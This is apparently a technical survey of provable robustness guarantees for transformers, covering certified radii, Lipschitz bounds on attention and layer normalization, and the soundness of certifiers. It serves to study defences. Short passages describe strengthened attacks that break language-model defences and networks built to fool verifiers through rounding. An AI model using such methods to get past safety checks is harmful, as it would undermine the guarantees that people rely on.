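# Provable guarantees about bounded perturbations in transformers

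## What a guarantee about a bounded perturbation says

A bounded perturbation is a change to a neural network's input or internal state whose size stays under a stated limit. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, it may be a small shift in the vectors that represent words, a few replaced words, or a vector added to a hidden layer while the model runs. A guarantee about such changes is a proof that none of them moves the output further than a stated amount. Testing cannot prove this, because it can check only finitely many of the infinitely many points within a given distance of an input. Most of the theory comes from research on adversarial examples, small deliberate changes that make a classifier give a different answer. Much of that work began with images and later moved to text.

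### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. From then on every position carries a vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, writes one block of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as two additions:

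$$x'_j = x_j + \sum_h y_j^{(h)}\big(\mathrm{LN}_1(x_1),\dots,\mathrm{LN}_1(x_n)\big), \qquad x''_j = x'_j + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}_2(x'_j)\big)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. LN is layer normalization, which recentres a vector, divides it by its spread and applies a learned scale and shift. The first addition comes from the attention heads, which carry information between positions. A head computes a query at one position and a key at that position and each earlier one, and the dot products of the query with the keys give the attention scores. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of another set of vectors, the values. The second addition comes from the feed-forward layer (MLP), which processes each position separately. GPT-2 small stacks 12 such blocks, with 12 heads in each and 768 numbers at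 each position.

After the last block, a final linear map produces the logits, one score for each possible next token, or for each class if the transformer is a classifier. The model chooses the token or class with the highest logit. The margin is the gap between that logit and the second highest, and a perturbation can change the decision only if it reduces the margin to zero.

### What a guarantee has to specify

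Two theorems about "robustness" can differ in the perturbations they cover, the output they bound, the inputs they hold for and the assumptions they need.

The changes that a guarantee covers form its perturbation set. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) picks one or two positions in a sentence and lets the embedding at each move anywhere within a distance $\epsilon$ of its original place. Nearly all the points within that distance correspond to no word. *CluCERT* (2025) instead counts replaced words, so a certified radius of 2 covers every sentence made by replacing at most two words of the original. Neither kind of guarantee implies the other in general, since replacing a single word can move its embedding much farther than a small $\epsilon$.

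Guarantees often bound only part of the computation that produces the model's answer. Shi and colleagues bound the difference between two class scores, which determines the model's choice between those classes. Ataei bounds the output of one attention head along a chosen direction. This can be the head's direct contribution to a logit margin if the scale of the final normalization is held fixed, but it excludes the head's effects through later layers.

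Guarantees also differ in whether they hold for every input, for one given input, or for an input drawn at random. The random version is the weakest for safety, because it allows the model to fail badly on rare inputs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness this way, as the probability that a random input has no neighbour within $\varepsilon$ with a different output, and proves an upper bound on it. If two independently drawn inputs lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other and get different outputs 3% of the time, robustness is at most 97%. Two independently drawn long texts will rarely be neighbours, so the bound for long texts will usually be close to 100%.

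The premises, which headlines tend to omit, are the proof's assumptions, for example that activations stay in some range or that the computer does exact arithmetic.

### Lipschitz constants and Jacobians

The simplest guarantee for every input at once is a Lipschitz constant, the smallest $K$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le K\,\|x-x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

Some functions have no Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) gives $e^x$ as an example, since its slope grows without limit, and $\tanh x$ as a function that does have one. The exponential does have a constant on a bounded interval, which is $e \approx 2.7$ on the interval from 0 to 1 and about 22,000 on the interval from 0 to 10. A constant for a stated region is called a local Lipschitz constant, and one for all inputs is called global. Like the exponential, the attention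 layer has no finite constant unless its inputs are bounded.

For a differentiable function, the global Lipschitz constant is the supremum, over all inputs, of the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. At each point, this norm is the largest factor by which the function can amplify an infinitesimal step. Computing Jacobians at sampled points therefore gives a lower bound on the constant, but a guarantee needs an upper bound, which sampling can't provide however many points are used.

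### From a margin to a radius

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turned a Lipschitz constant into a statement about decisions. Suppose class $c$ wins at input $x$ with margin $m$, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes the logits by a vector $\Delta$. If $L$ is the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm, or any upper bound on it, then $\|\Delta\| \le L\|\delta\|$. The lead of $c$ over a rival $j$ changes by $\Delta_c - \Delta_j$, which is the inner product of $\Delta$ with a vector that has $1$ in place $c$, $-1$ in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. It stays positive against every rival as long as

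$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is a certified radius. With a margin of 2 and $L = 10$ it comes to $2/14.14 \approx 0.141$.

The decision can change at the certified radius of 0.141, but it doesn't have to. A model with one input number $t$ and the two logits $1 - 10t/\sqrt2$ and $-1 + 10t/\sqrt2$ has a Lipschitz constant of 10 and a margin of 2 at $t=0$, and its logits tie at $t = \sqrt2/10 \approx 0.141$. If the first logit is $1 + 10t/\sqrt2$ instead, the constant, the margin and the certified radius are the same, but both logits change by the same amount as $t$ varies, so the decision never changes. The two models get the same radius because the formula uses only the length of $\Delta$, not its direction.

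One fix is to bound each difference of logits directly. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses a check from earlier work by Leino and colleagues. Each rival class $j$ gets its own constant $L_j$, and an input passes at radius $\varepsilon$ if its lead over each rival exceeds $L_j\varepsilon$. In the example with the flipped sign, that constant is zero, so the input passes at every radius.

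The guaranteed radius also depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) derives the radius $m/(2^{1-1/p}L_p)$ for a general $p$-norm. The factor $2^{1-1/p}$ is $\sqrt2$ for the Euclidean norm and 2 for the norm that measures the largest change in any one coordinate. Radii in different norms cannot be compared directly. If each of 768 coordinates can move by $r$ at once, the total Euclidean change can reach $27.7r$, so a Euclidean radius of 0.141 covers simultaneous shifts of only about 0.005 per coordinate.

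### Sound, loose and vacuous bounds

A certificate is a computed bound that provably holds for every member of the perturbation set. Ataei's version is a number at least as large as the true worst case, and the excess is the gap. A method is sound if it never understates the worst case. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a certifier that rejects every input is sound. Murray calls such a certifier vacuous, and the word also fits any true bound that is too weak to rule out an outcome someone cares about.

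The usual way to bound $L$ for a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers, but the product can be far larger than the true constant. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, give the example of a linear network with 110 layers whose true constant is about 235, while the product is about $10^{10}$. With a margin of 2, the true constant would certify a radius of 0.006, and the product certifies about $1.4\times10^{-10}$. Both radii are correct, but the second is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic on numbers near one, so it covers no change anyone would make.

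Most certifiers solve a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer bounds the answer to the original one. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that when the relaxation is too loose for some input, the verifier cannot certify that input, no matter how stable the model is there. Ataei concludes that nobody can tell from the certificate alone whether the certificate is weak or the model is fragile.

### How firm the proof is

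A deterministic proof covers the whole perturbation set if its premises hold, but they can fail. Nearly all such proofs assume the network computes with real numbers, while deployed networks round after every operation. Murray tested an earlier certifier, by Tobler and colleagues, whose code has a formal proof of correctness. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, far too small to matter. Murray then edited the classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by adding a bias of one million to each neuron of the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. This edit changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but it makes the rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic about a million times larger. The certifier still passed 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and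 for 24 of those a search found an image within that radius that the running network classified differently.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, report that networks built to exploit such details of the deployment environment defeated every verifier they tested. Ignoring these details looks close to harmless for an honestly trained model, but it matters when the weights come from someone with a reason to cheat. Murray's new certifier fixes this problem for small dense networks by adding a proved bound on the rounding error.

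Some proofs hold only with a stated confidence. Randomized smoothing, which replaces a model by its majority answer over randomly altered inputs, estimates that majority from samples, typically 10,000 to 100,000 per input according to Delattre and Cao. The certificate is correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ limits the chance that the samples give a misleading estimate, not the fraction of perturbations that change the answer. If the estimate is good, the guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius. With $\alpha = 0.001$, a thousand attempted certifications produce at most one false certificate on average.

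Other results are theorems that depend on empirical estimates. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) proves probabilistic certificates for language models, one of which assumes that certain upper bounds exist for each module and that the user knows them. If the user estimates these bounds from sample prompts, the reliability of the conclusion depends on how well the samples represent other prompts. The CLEVER score, a popular estimate of the distance to the nearest decision boundary, lacks even a conditional proof, so the survey *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) does not count it as a certificate.

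When an attack fails, a different attack may still succeed. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a strengthened attack against several language model defences. Most of the deterministic defences dropped to nearly 0% measured robustness. Defences that randomize the input still showed over 60% against an attacker who could append 20 tokens. Chen and colleagues did not believe the 60% figure, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means, and concluded that the randomness had hampered the attack's search without removing the weak points.

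### The bracket

A successful attack, by contrast, does prove something. If a perturbation of size 0.5 changes the decision, the true radius (the size of the smallest perturbation that does so) is at most 0.5. A certificate bounds the same quantity from below, which is how *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) defines the term. Together they give

$$r_{\text{certified}} \;\le\; r_{\text{true}} \;\le\; r_{\text{attack}},$$

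and a narrow bracket is the one cheap way to find out whether a small certified radius reflects the model or the method.

Shi and colleagues computed both ends for small transformers they had trained to classify Yelp reviews. The table gives averages over ten test sentences for a change to one embedding, measured in the Euclidean norm. Interval bounds, the older method, track a separate range for each number in the network. Linear bounds, their own method, also track how those numbers depend on the input.

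| Layers | Certified radius, interval bounds | Certified radius, linear bounds | Distance to the nearest word that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

With one layer, the range for the true radius is narrow enough to be informative. With three layers, its ends differ by a factor of 15, and the interval bounds are vacuous. The upper end hardly changes with depth, which suggests that most of the decline in the certified radius comes from the method. This evidence is not conclusive, because the upper end comes from a search over real words, and a search over all points in the ball might find a smaller perturbation.

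Tsuzuku and colleagues examined where such a gap comes from in a small image classifier. For an ordinarily trained network, their computed bound on the global Lipschitz constant was about 40 times the largest slope they found. Using a local constant instead of a global one tightened the bound by only a factor of 1.13, and a factor of 1.82 remained between the local estimate and the smallest attack. These factors are estimates because the slopes came from a search, but they differ enough to attribute nearly all the looseness to the computed constant. The certificates became useful mostly because the network changed. After training that rewarded a large certified radius, the factor of 40 fell to 1.42 and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. For comparison, the median attack that broke the ordinary network had size 0.97.

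### Stable and wrong

A guarantee of this kind shows that the model's answer stays the same, but not whether it should. In the extreme case, a model that ignores its input has a Lipschitz constant of zero and an infinite certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that their training method would produce such a constant function if the required radius were large enough.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a published model with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST for changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered test images within that limit until people read a different digit. The model agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and 12% of those altered by hand. If the certificate guarantees that the model still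 classifies an altered 3 as a 3, but people now read it as a 5, the certificate proves that the model is wrong.

The hand-made changes altered the human reading less often at a smaller radius, in 26% of cases at 0.3 compared with 88% at 0.4. But no simple choice of distance removes the difficulty. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance which always puts inputs of the same class closer than inputs of another class is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. In text, the difficulty arises even at the smallest possible radius, because a sentiment classifier with a certificate for any one replaced word must give "the film was good" and "the film was bad" the same label.

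## How far one attention layer can move its output

Most parts of a transformer have Lipschitz constants that are easy to find. In the Euclidean norm, a linear map's constant is the largest singular value of its matrix, and simple activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a constant of 1. Attention is harder because both the weights and the values being averaged depend on the input.

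### Dot-product attention has no global constant

Kim and colleagues proved that ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant by finding a derivative that grows without limit. They first treat a head with one number per token instead of a vector, and they leave out the value matrix, which is only a linear map. The score of token $j$ at position $i$ is then $a\,x_i x_j$, where the number $a$ combines the query and key weights. Softmax turns these scores into weights $P_{ij}$, and the output is the average $f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}x_j$. Its derivative with respect to the position's own token is

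$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = P_{ii} + a\,\mathrm{Var}_i + a\,P_{ii}\,x_i\,(x_i - f_i), \qquad \mathrm{Var}_i = \sum_j P_{ij}x_j^2 - \Big(\sum_j P_{ij}x_j\Big)^2.$$

The first term is the token's effect as a value, the second is its effect as a query, and the third is its effect as a key. $\mathrm{Var}_i$ is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights.

When $x_i = 0$, every score at position $i$ is zero, so all $N$ weights equal $1/N$ regardless of the other tokens' values. The third term vanishes, and the derivative is $1/N$ plus $a$ times the ordinary variance of the tokens. That variance can be arbitrarily large, so the derivative is unbounded.

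Three tokens are enough to see this. With tokens $(0, t, -t)$ and $a = 1$, the variance is $2t^2/3$ and the derivative at the first token is

$$\frac13 + \frac{2t^2}{3},$$

which is 1 at $t=1$, 67 at $t = 10$ and about 6,667 at $t=100$. These slopes belong to real movements of the output. At $t=10$, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to about 5.76. The movement can't continue at that rate, because an average of the tokens has to stay between $-10$ and $10$. As $t$ grows, the steep stretch narrows to a width of about $1/t$ while its slope grows like $t^2$, and a Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest point.

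The general proof has the same form, with a covariance matrix in place of the variance, and it holds in every $p$-norm as long as the weight matrices are not zero. The Jacobian remains unbounded when the queries and keys have bias terms, since some other token value then makes the query zero. It also remains unbounded with a causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones, because the last position still attends to every token. The example with three tokens shows that long sequences aren't necessary. When Kim and colleagues optimized the inputs of a trained head to make its Jacobian as large as possible, the norm kept growing.

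### Attention by distance

Kim and colleagues also proposed a replacement, L2 attention, which scores a key by its distance from the query. If $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors and $d_h$ is their length, the weights are

$$P_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|q_i - k_j\|^2}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

This change alone is not enough. If the query and key matrices differ and the key matrix has full rank, one can place the other tokens so that all the keys are at the same, arbitrarily large distance from the query $q_i$. The weights are then uniform while the tokens can be arbitrarily far apart, so the original problem remains.

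The remedy is to use the same matrix for queries and keys. A token's query then equals its key, so its distance to itself is zero and its weight before normalization is always 1. A token at distance $z$ gets a weight of $e^{-z^2}$ before normalization, in suitable units, and this shrinks much faster than $z^2$ grows. Far-off tokens therefore contribute almost nothing to the variance. The key lemma makes this exact. The weighted average of the squared distances from token $i$ is at most the number $c$ that solves

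$$c\,e^{c+1} = N-1.$$

For 3 tokens, $c$ is about 0.46, and for 1,000 tokens it is only about 4.4. For the tokens $(0,t,-t)$ with unit weights, the derivative at the first token is $(1+4t^2e^{-t^2})/(1+2e^{-t^2})$. It never exceeds 1.65, and at $t=10$ it is 1 because the first token attends only to itself.

For a full layer with several heads, in the norm that measures the largest change in any coordinate, the bound is

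$$\mathrm{Lip}_\infty \le \big(4c + d_h^{-1/2}\big)\,w_O\,w_Q\,w_V .$$

The last three factors measure the weights, where the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. $w_O$ is the norm of the transpose of $W_O$, the matrix that combines the heads. $w_V$ is the largest norm among the transposes of the value matrices $W_V^h$, one for each head $h$. $w_Q$ is the largest product, over all heads, of the norm of the query matrix $W_Q^h$ and the norm of its transpose. With $d_h = 64$, the first factor is 17.8 for 1,000 tokens and 33.7 for 100,000, so it less than doubles when the text is a hundred times longer. The Euclidean bound has an additional factor of $\sqrt N$, and Kim and colleagues could not settle whether it is necessary. For the coordinate norm, they searched for inputs of length 100 to 1,000 where the output of a head of width one changes steeply. The steepest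 slopes they found grew at about the same rate as the bound, so the logarithmic growth looks right even if the constant is too large.

Accuracy fell modestly in tests on Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, where the models predicted the next character. The table gives the test loss (lower is better) at a fixed learning rate. The last row is for models that divide each attention layer's output by the layer's Lipschitz bound, which makes its Lipschitz constant at most 1.

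| Attention | 2 layers | 10 layers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.025 | 1.017 (8 layers) |
| L2, shared queries and keys | 1.168 | 1.019 | 1.008 (12 layers) |
| L2, divided by its bound | 1.246 | 1.072 | 1.029 (16 layers) |

Dot-product models failed to train beyond 10 layers in this setting, while both L2 versions trained at 18 layers, the deepest model that fitted on the GPU. In separate runs with tuned learning rates, replacing the dot product with a distance had almost no effect on performance, sharing the matrices reduced it slightly, and dividing by the bound reduced it noticeably more. Results from models of this size are weak evidence of how these changes would affect a large language model.

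### The softmax is not the cause

The softmax output changes by at most half as much as the attention scores do, even though the softmax is the only part of attention that is not polynomial in the tokens. Nair (2025) proved this bound for every $p$-norm in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* and showed that no smaller constant works. Earlier papers often used a constant of 1, which Luo and colleagues also correct in their survey.

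Ataei gives a sharper form, which uses the fact that adding the same number to all scores leaves the weights unchanged. For two score vectors $s$ and $s'$ with weights $\sigma(s)$ and $\sigma(s')$,

$$\|\sigma(s)-\sigma(s')\|_1 \le \tfrac12\big(\max_j (s_j-s'_j) - \min_j (s_j-s'_j)\big).$$

To prove the inequality, we start with a small change $u$ in the scores, which changes each weight $p_j$ by $p_j(u_j - \bar u)$, where $\bar u$ is the weighted mean of $u$. The absolute values of these changes add up to the mean absolute deviation of $u$, which is at most half its range. Adding up these bounds over small steps from $s$ to $s'$ gives the result.

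The amount of attention that moves from some tokens to others is the total variation distance between the two sets of weights, which is half the left-hand side. It is therefore at most a quarter of the largest change in the difference between two scores. For example, if two tokens have equal scores and one score rises by 0.4, the bound is 0.1 and the actual amount is 0.099.

Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, computed how much attention can move from a particular starting point. If every score may change by a small amount $\delta$ in either direction, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most $\theta\delta$ to first order, and some choice of directions reaches this value. The factor is

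$$\theta(p) = 4\max_S\, p(S)\,\big(1-p(S)\big),$$

where $S$ ranges over sets of tokens and $p(S)$ is their total weight. It equals 1 whenever some set of tokens holds exactly half the attention, as with weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. If one token holds 0.9 of the attention, $\theta$ is $4 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.36$.

Emadi measured a lower bound on $\theta$ in three language models with 774 million parameters during their first 2,000 training steps. Attention became more concentrated, with the average weight on the most attended token rising from 0.010 to 0.174, but the median of the bound stayed at or above 0.995 in every sampled layer. Only a minority of positions, those with one dominant token, were much less sensitive. The worst case for the softmax is therefore harmless but close to the typical case, at least early in training.

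The large changes in output come from the steps before and after the softmax. In the example with tokens $(0, 10, -10)$, moving the first token by a small $\delta$ changes its scores with the other two by $10\delta$ and $-10\delta$, because a score is a product of two tokens. About $3.3\delta$ of attention then moves from the token at $-10$ to the token at $10$. These tokens are 20 apart, so the output moves by about $67\delta$. The $t^2$ appears because token size enters once through the scores and once through the values. Ataei attributes the difficulty of certification to the same product of query and key, which makes the exact worst case of even one head NP-hard to compute in general.

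The softmax bound also limits how far a head's output can move when its values are fixed. If every difference between two scores changes by at most $\Delta$, the output along any direction changes by at most $\Delta/4$ times the spread of the values in that direction. In the example, this bound is $(20\delta/4)\times 20 = 100\delta$, and the actual change is about $67\delta$. Deriving a Lipschitz constant from this bound requires a limit on the size of the tokens.

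### Are transformers Lipschitz?

People often shorten the theorem of Kim and colleagues to "transformers are not Lipschitz". That is true of an attention layer that accepts arbitrary inputs. Most modern transformers, though, place a normalization layer in front of each attention layer, an arrangement called pre-normalization. In full, layer normalization is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}} + \beta,$$

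where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero.

However large $x$ is, the root-mean-square size of the normalized output is at most the largest entry of $|\gamma|$ plus the largest entry of $|\beta|$, so the inputs to attention always lie in a fixed ball. Normalization also has a finite Lipschitz constant, at most the largest entry of $|\gamma|$ divided by $\sqrt\epsilon$, which is about 316 for unit scale and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$. Attention is smooth, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant on that ball, and therefore so does normalization followed by attention.

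The second consequence depends on $\epsilon$. Without $\epsilon$, the slope of normalization is $1/\sigma$ for unit scale, which grows without bound as the entries of $x$ become equal. Theoretical papers sometimes leave $\epsilon$ out, and then a bound on the attention layer alone does not give a bound on normalization followed by attention.

Emadi turned the argument into a theorem for pre-normalized layers. It measures a change by the root-mean-square size of the change at the worst affected token. For inputs whose tokens have root-mean-square size at most $B$, the attention layer has a constant of at most

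$$L_{\mathrm{att}} = \|W_O\|\sum_h\left(\|W_V^h\| + \frac{2dB^2}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,\|W_Q^h\|\,\|W_K^h\|\,\|W_V^h\|\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each token's vector and the matrix norms are largest singular values. A complete layer then has a constant of at most $(1+L_{\mathrm{LN}}L_{\mathrm{att}})(1+L_{\mathrm{LN}}L_{\mathrm{MLP}})$, where $L_{\mathrm{LN}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ are the constants of normalization and of the feed-forward layer. The ones come from the residual stream, which passes each change on unaltered. The theorem assumes that queries, keys and values have no bias terms. Its result does not depend on the length of the text.

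For a layer with the dimensions of GPT-2 small (768 entries, 12 heads of width 64), the bound for the attention half is about 730,000 if all the matrices have norm 1 and normalization has unit scale and no shift. Each head contributes $1 + 2\times768/8 = 193$, so 12 heads contribute 2,316, and normalization multiplies this by 316. Under this bound, a change of one millionth in the residual stream could move the output by as much as 0.73.

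The estimate multiplies the worst case of normalization by the worst case of attention, and the two can occur together. If all entries of one token's residual stream are equal, the slope of normalization reaches 316 and the normalized vector is zero. A zero vector entering an attention head is the bad case in the proof of Kim and colleagues, provided the other tokens are far apart. For a single head with norms of 1, the formula gives a constant of about 61,000, and suitable weights and tokens reach a slope of about 30,000 at such a point. So the true constant can be within a factor of about two of the estimate.

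The bound is useless because it has to hold for every conceivable residual stream. The worst-case slope of normalization is about 316, but at a token whose entries have a standard deviation of 1, the slope is about 1. Only experiments can show whether any text brings a trained model near the worst case. Kim and colleagues had already warned that knowing a function is Lipschitz helps little if its constant may be enormous.

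Other designs need slightly different premises. The original transformer normalizes after each layer instead of before it, so every attention layer except the first receives normalized vectors, and the first needs a separate limit on embedding size. Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root-mean-square size without subtracting the mean. Emadi's theorem does not cover RMSNorm, but *ROAD* (2026), a paper on distilling models through adversarial training, proves a bound for a transformer head that combines RMSNorm, again with a positive $\epsilon$, and cosine attention, whose scores depend only on the angle between query and key. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses the same reasoning to treat transformer layers with bounded inputs as Lipschitz. None of these results guarantees that a trained network's constant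 is small, and multiplying constants across layers loosens the bound further.

### Bounds when the tokens have limited size

A more useful question is how steep attention is when its tokens have the sizes that occur in practice. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, answered it for a single head whose $n$ input tokens each have length at most $R$. They write $A$ for the matrix that produces the scores and $V$ for the value matrix. The Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm over all tokens together is then at most

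$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}\,.$$

Apart from small terms, this is $3.5\,\|V\|\|A\|R^2\sqrt n$. The factor $R^2$ has the same origin as the $t^2$ in the scalar example. The factor $\sqrt n$ is new. If all $n$ positions attend to one token and that token moves by $\delta$, each output also moves by $\delta$, so the total change has Euclidean length $\sqrt n\,\delta$. Emadi's bound has no such factor because it measures only the change in the most affected token, and converting it to the Euclidean norm can reintroduce the $\sqrt n$.

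Castin and colleagues also proved that some inputs really do reach this growth in $n$. If $V$ is the identity, the constant is at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{1+(n-1)e^{-2\gamma R^2}},$$

where $\gamma$ is a number computed from the eigenvalues of $A$. The inputs behind it consist of one token in one place and $n-1$ tokens together in another. In trained BERT (a language model from 2018 that reads text in both directions) and GPT-2, the product $\gamma R^2$ was between about 100 and 1,000. The exponential is then negligible for any text that could exist, and the lower bound is practically $\sqrt{n-1}$.

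Castin and colleagues call their bound tight, meaning tight in its growth with $n$. But the two formulas differ by a factor of about $3.5\|A\|R^2$, which is several hundred or more in these models because $\|A\|$ is at least $\gamma$. Part of this difference reflects the layer's actual steepness, because its slope at other inputs grows like $R^2$. It is unclear how large that part is at a given $R$ and $n$.

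For very long inputs another bound takes over, which does not depend on the length at all:

$$\|V\|\,(1+3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

The length-free bound treats the tokens as a distribution instead of a list, so adding more tokens of the same kind does not change it. With $\|V\| = 1$ and $\|A\|R^2 = 1$, it is about 30, which is smaller than the first bound for texts longer than 58 tokens. With $\|A\|R^2 = 100$, the low end for the trained models, it is about $10^{89}$, while the first bound is only about 11,000 for 1,000 tokens. At that value, the length-free bound is smaller only for texts of more than $10^{170}$ tokens. Castin and colleagues found extremely long inputs that come close to the exponential, so it is not an artefact of the proof.

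If the tokens' directions are fixed and their lengths grow, then for almost every choice of directions, each position ends up attending to a single token. The attention weights stop responding to small changes, and the slope settles at no more than $\|V\|\sqrt n$, regardless of $R$. The exceptions are inputs where tokens tie for the highest score, such as $(0, t, -t)$, where all three tie at the first position. A random input will almost never be an exact tie, but a certificate has to cover every point in its perturbation set, and an attacker would search for points near the ties.

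Language models that generate text use causal masks, which tighten the first bound by replacing $4n+1$ with $n+1$. This halves the bound when $R$ is large.

Castin and colleagues ran passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles through BERT and GPT-2, and computed the norm of the attention layer's Jacobian at each passage. In BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the norm grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, clearly slower than the worst case of $\sqrt n$. It did grow like $\sqrt n$ on adversarial inputs that set one token against all the others. The adversarial tokens were about as large as real ones in BERT, but in the random GPT-2 they had to be almost four times as large (100 against 27.7) to produce this growth.

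Trained GPT-2 was the exception, because its slope on real text sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt n$. This does not contradict the theorem, which holds $R$ fixed, whereas the normalized tokens in GPT-2 seem to change in size with the length of the text. But a bound computed for short passages may not hold for long ones, even in the same layer. The hostile inputs are vectors fed directly to an attention layer, and the experiments do not show that any text would produce them.

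### Using the attention pattern

The bound of Castin and colleagues takes account of the size of the tokens and ignores where the head attends. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, put the attention weights back in. Let $X$ be the matrix of tokens, $P$ the matrix of attention weights and $p_i$ its $i$-th row. The Jacobian of a head at $X$ then has norm at most

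$$\|V\|\left(\|P\| + 2\|X\|^2\|A\|\,\max_i \|M(p_i)\|\right), \qquad M(p)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top.$$

The first term accounts for how the values change, and the second accounts for how the attention weights change. $M(p)$ is the Jacobian of the softmax. Its norm is at most 1/2 but can be much smaller. The norm is 0.18 when the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.01 when 100 tokens have equal weight.

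Computing this norm exactly for every position is slow, so Yudin and colleagues bound it using only the two largest weights $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$:

$$\|M(p)\| \le p_{(1)}\big(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}\big).$$

This bound is exact in both examples above. In ViT-L, a large transformer for images, it exceeded the true norm by 3.5% on average. A formula by Nair that uses only the largest weight, $2p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)})$, exceeded it by 85%, and the largest weight alone was about 21 times too large. These figures are for the softmax alone. For whole heads, Yudin and colleagues found that their bound was smaller than earlier ones in every head and layer, using 5,000 images, each cut into 196 tokens.

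The bounds can be compared by hand for the tokens $(0,10,-10)$ with unit weights. The second and third tokens attend almost entirely to themselves, and the first attends evenly to all three, so the largest norm of the softmax Jacobian is 1/3. The table also includes a second bound by Yudin and colleagues, $\|V\|(\sqrt n + 2\sqrt n R^2\|A\|)$, which does not use the attention pattern and improves on Castin's bound by a factor of about 1.7 for large $R$.

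| Quantity | Norm | Inputs covered | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True slope | Euclidean | this input | 67 |
| Yudin and colleagues, with attention pattern | Euclidean | this input | 134 |
| Emadi, for tokens of limited size | Worst token | all tokens up to 10 | 201 |
| Yudin and colleagues, without pattern | Euclidean | all tokens up to 10 | 348 |
| Castin and colleagues | Euclidean | all tokens up to 10 | 624 |
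| Castin and colleagues, independent of length | Euclidean | all tokens up to 10 | about $2\times10^{89}$ |

The bound that uses the attention pattern is within a factor of two of the true value here, but it covers less. It can also lose its advantage in long texts, because $\|X\|^2$ may grow in proportion to $n$, faster than the $\sqrt n$ factor in the other Euclidean bounds. It then stays tighter only if the softmax norm is small enough to compensate, as it was for the images of 196 tokens.

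Whether the attention pattern tightens the bound depends on the norm used to measure changes in the scores. For equal weights on 1,000 tokens, the softmax norm in this bound is 0.001, while Emadi's factor $\theta$ is 1, the maximum. Both are correct, because a change of $\delta$ in all 1,000 scores has size $\delta$ in Emadi's measure and $31.6\,\delta$ in the Euclidean norm. Changing the query changes all the scores at once, so a small Euclidean softmax norm does not by itself mean that a head with spread-out attention is stable.

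Yudin and colleagues also used their bound in training, with a penalty that pushes attention to be either nearly uniform or concentrated on one token. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, accuracy under one standard attack rose from 13.1% to 18.9%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. Under a stronger attack method with perturbations half as large, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%. The penalty considerably reduced the whole model's measured slope at the test images, but this evidently did not prevent most of the damage.

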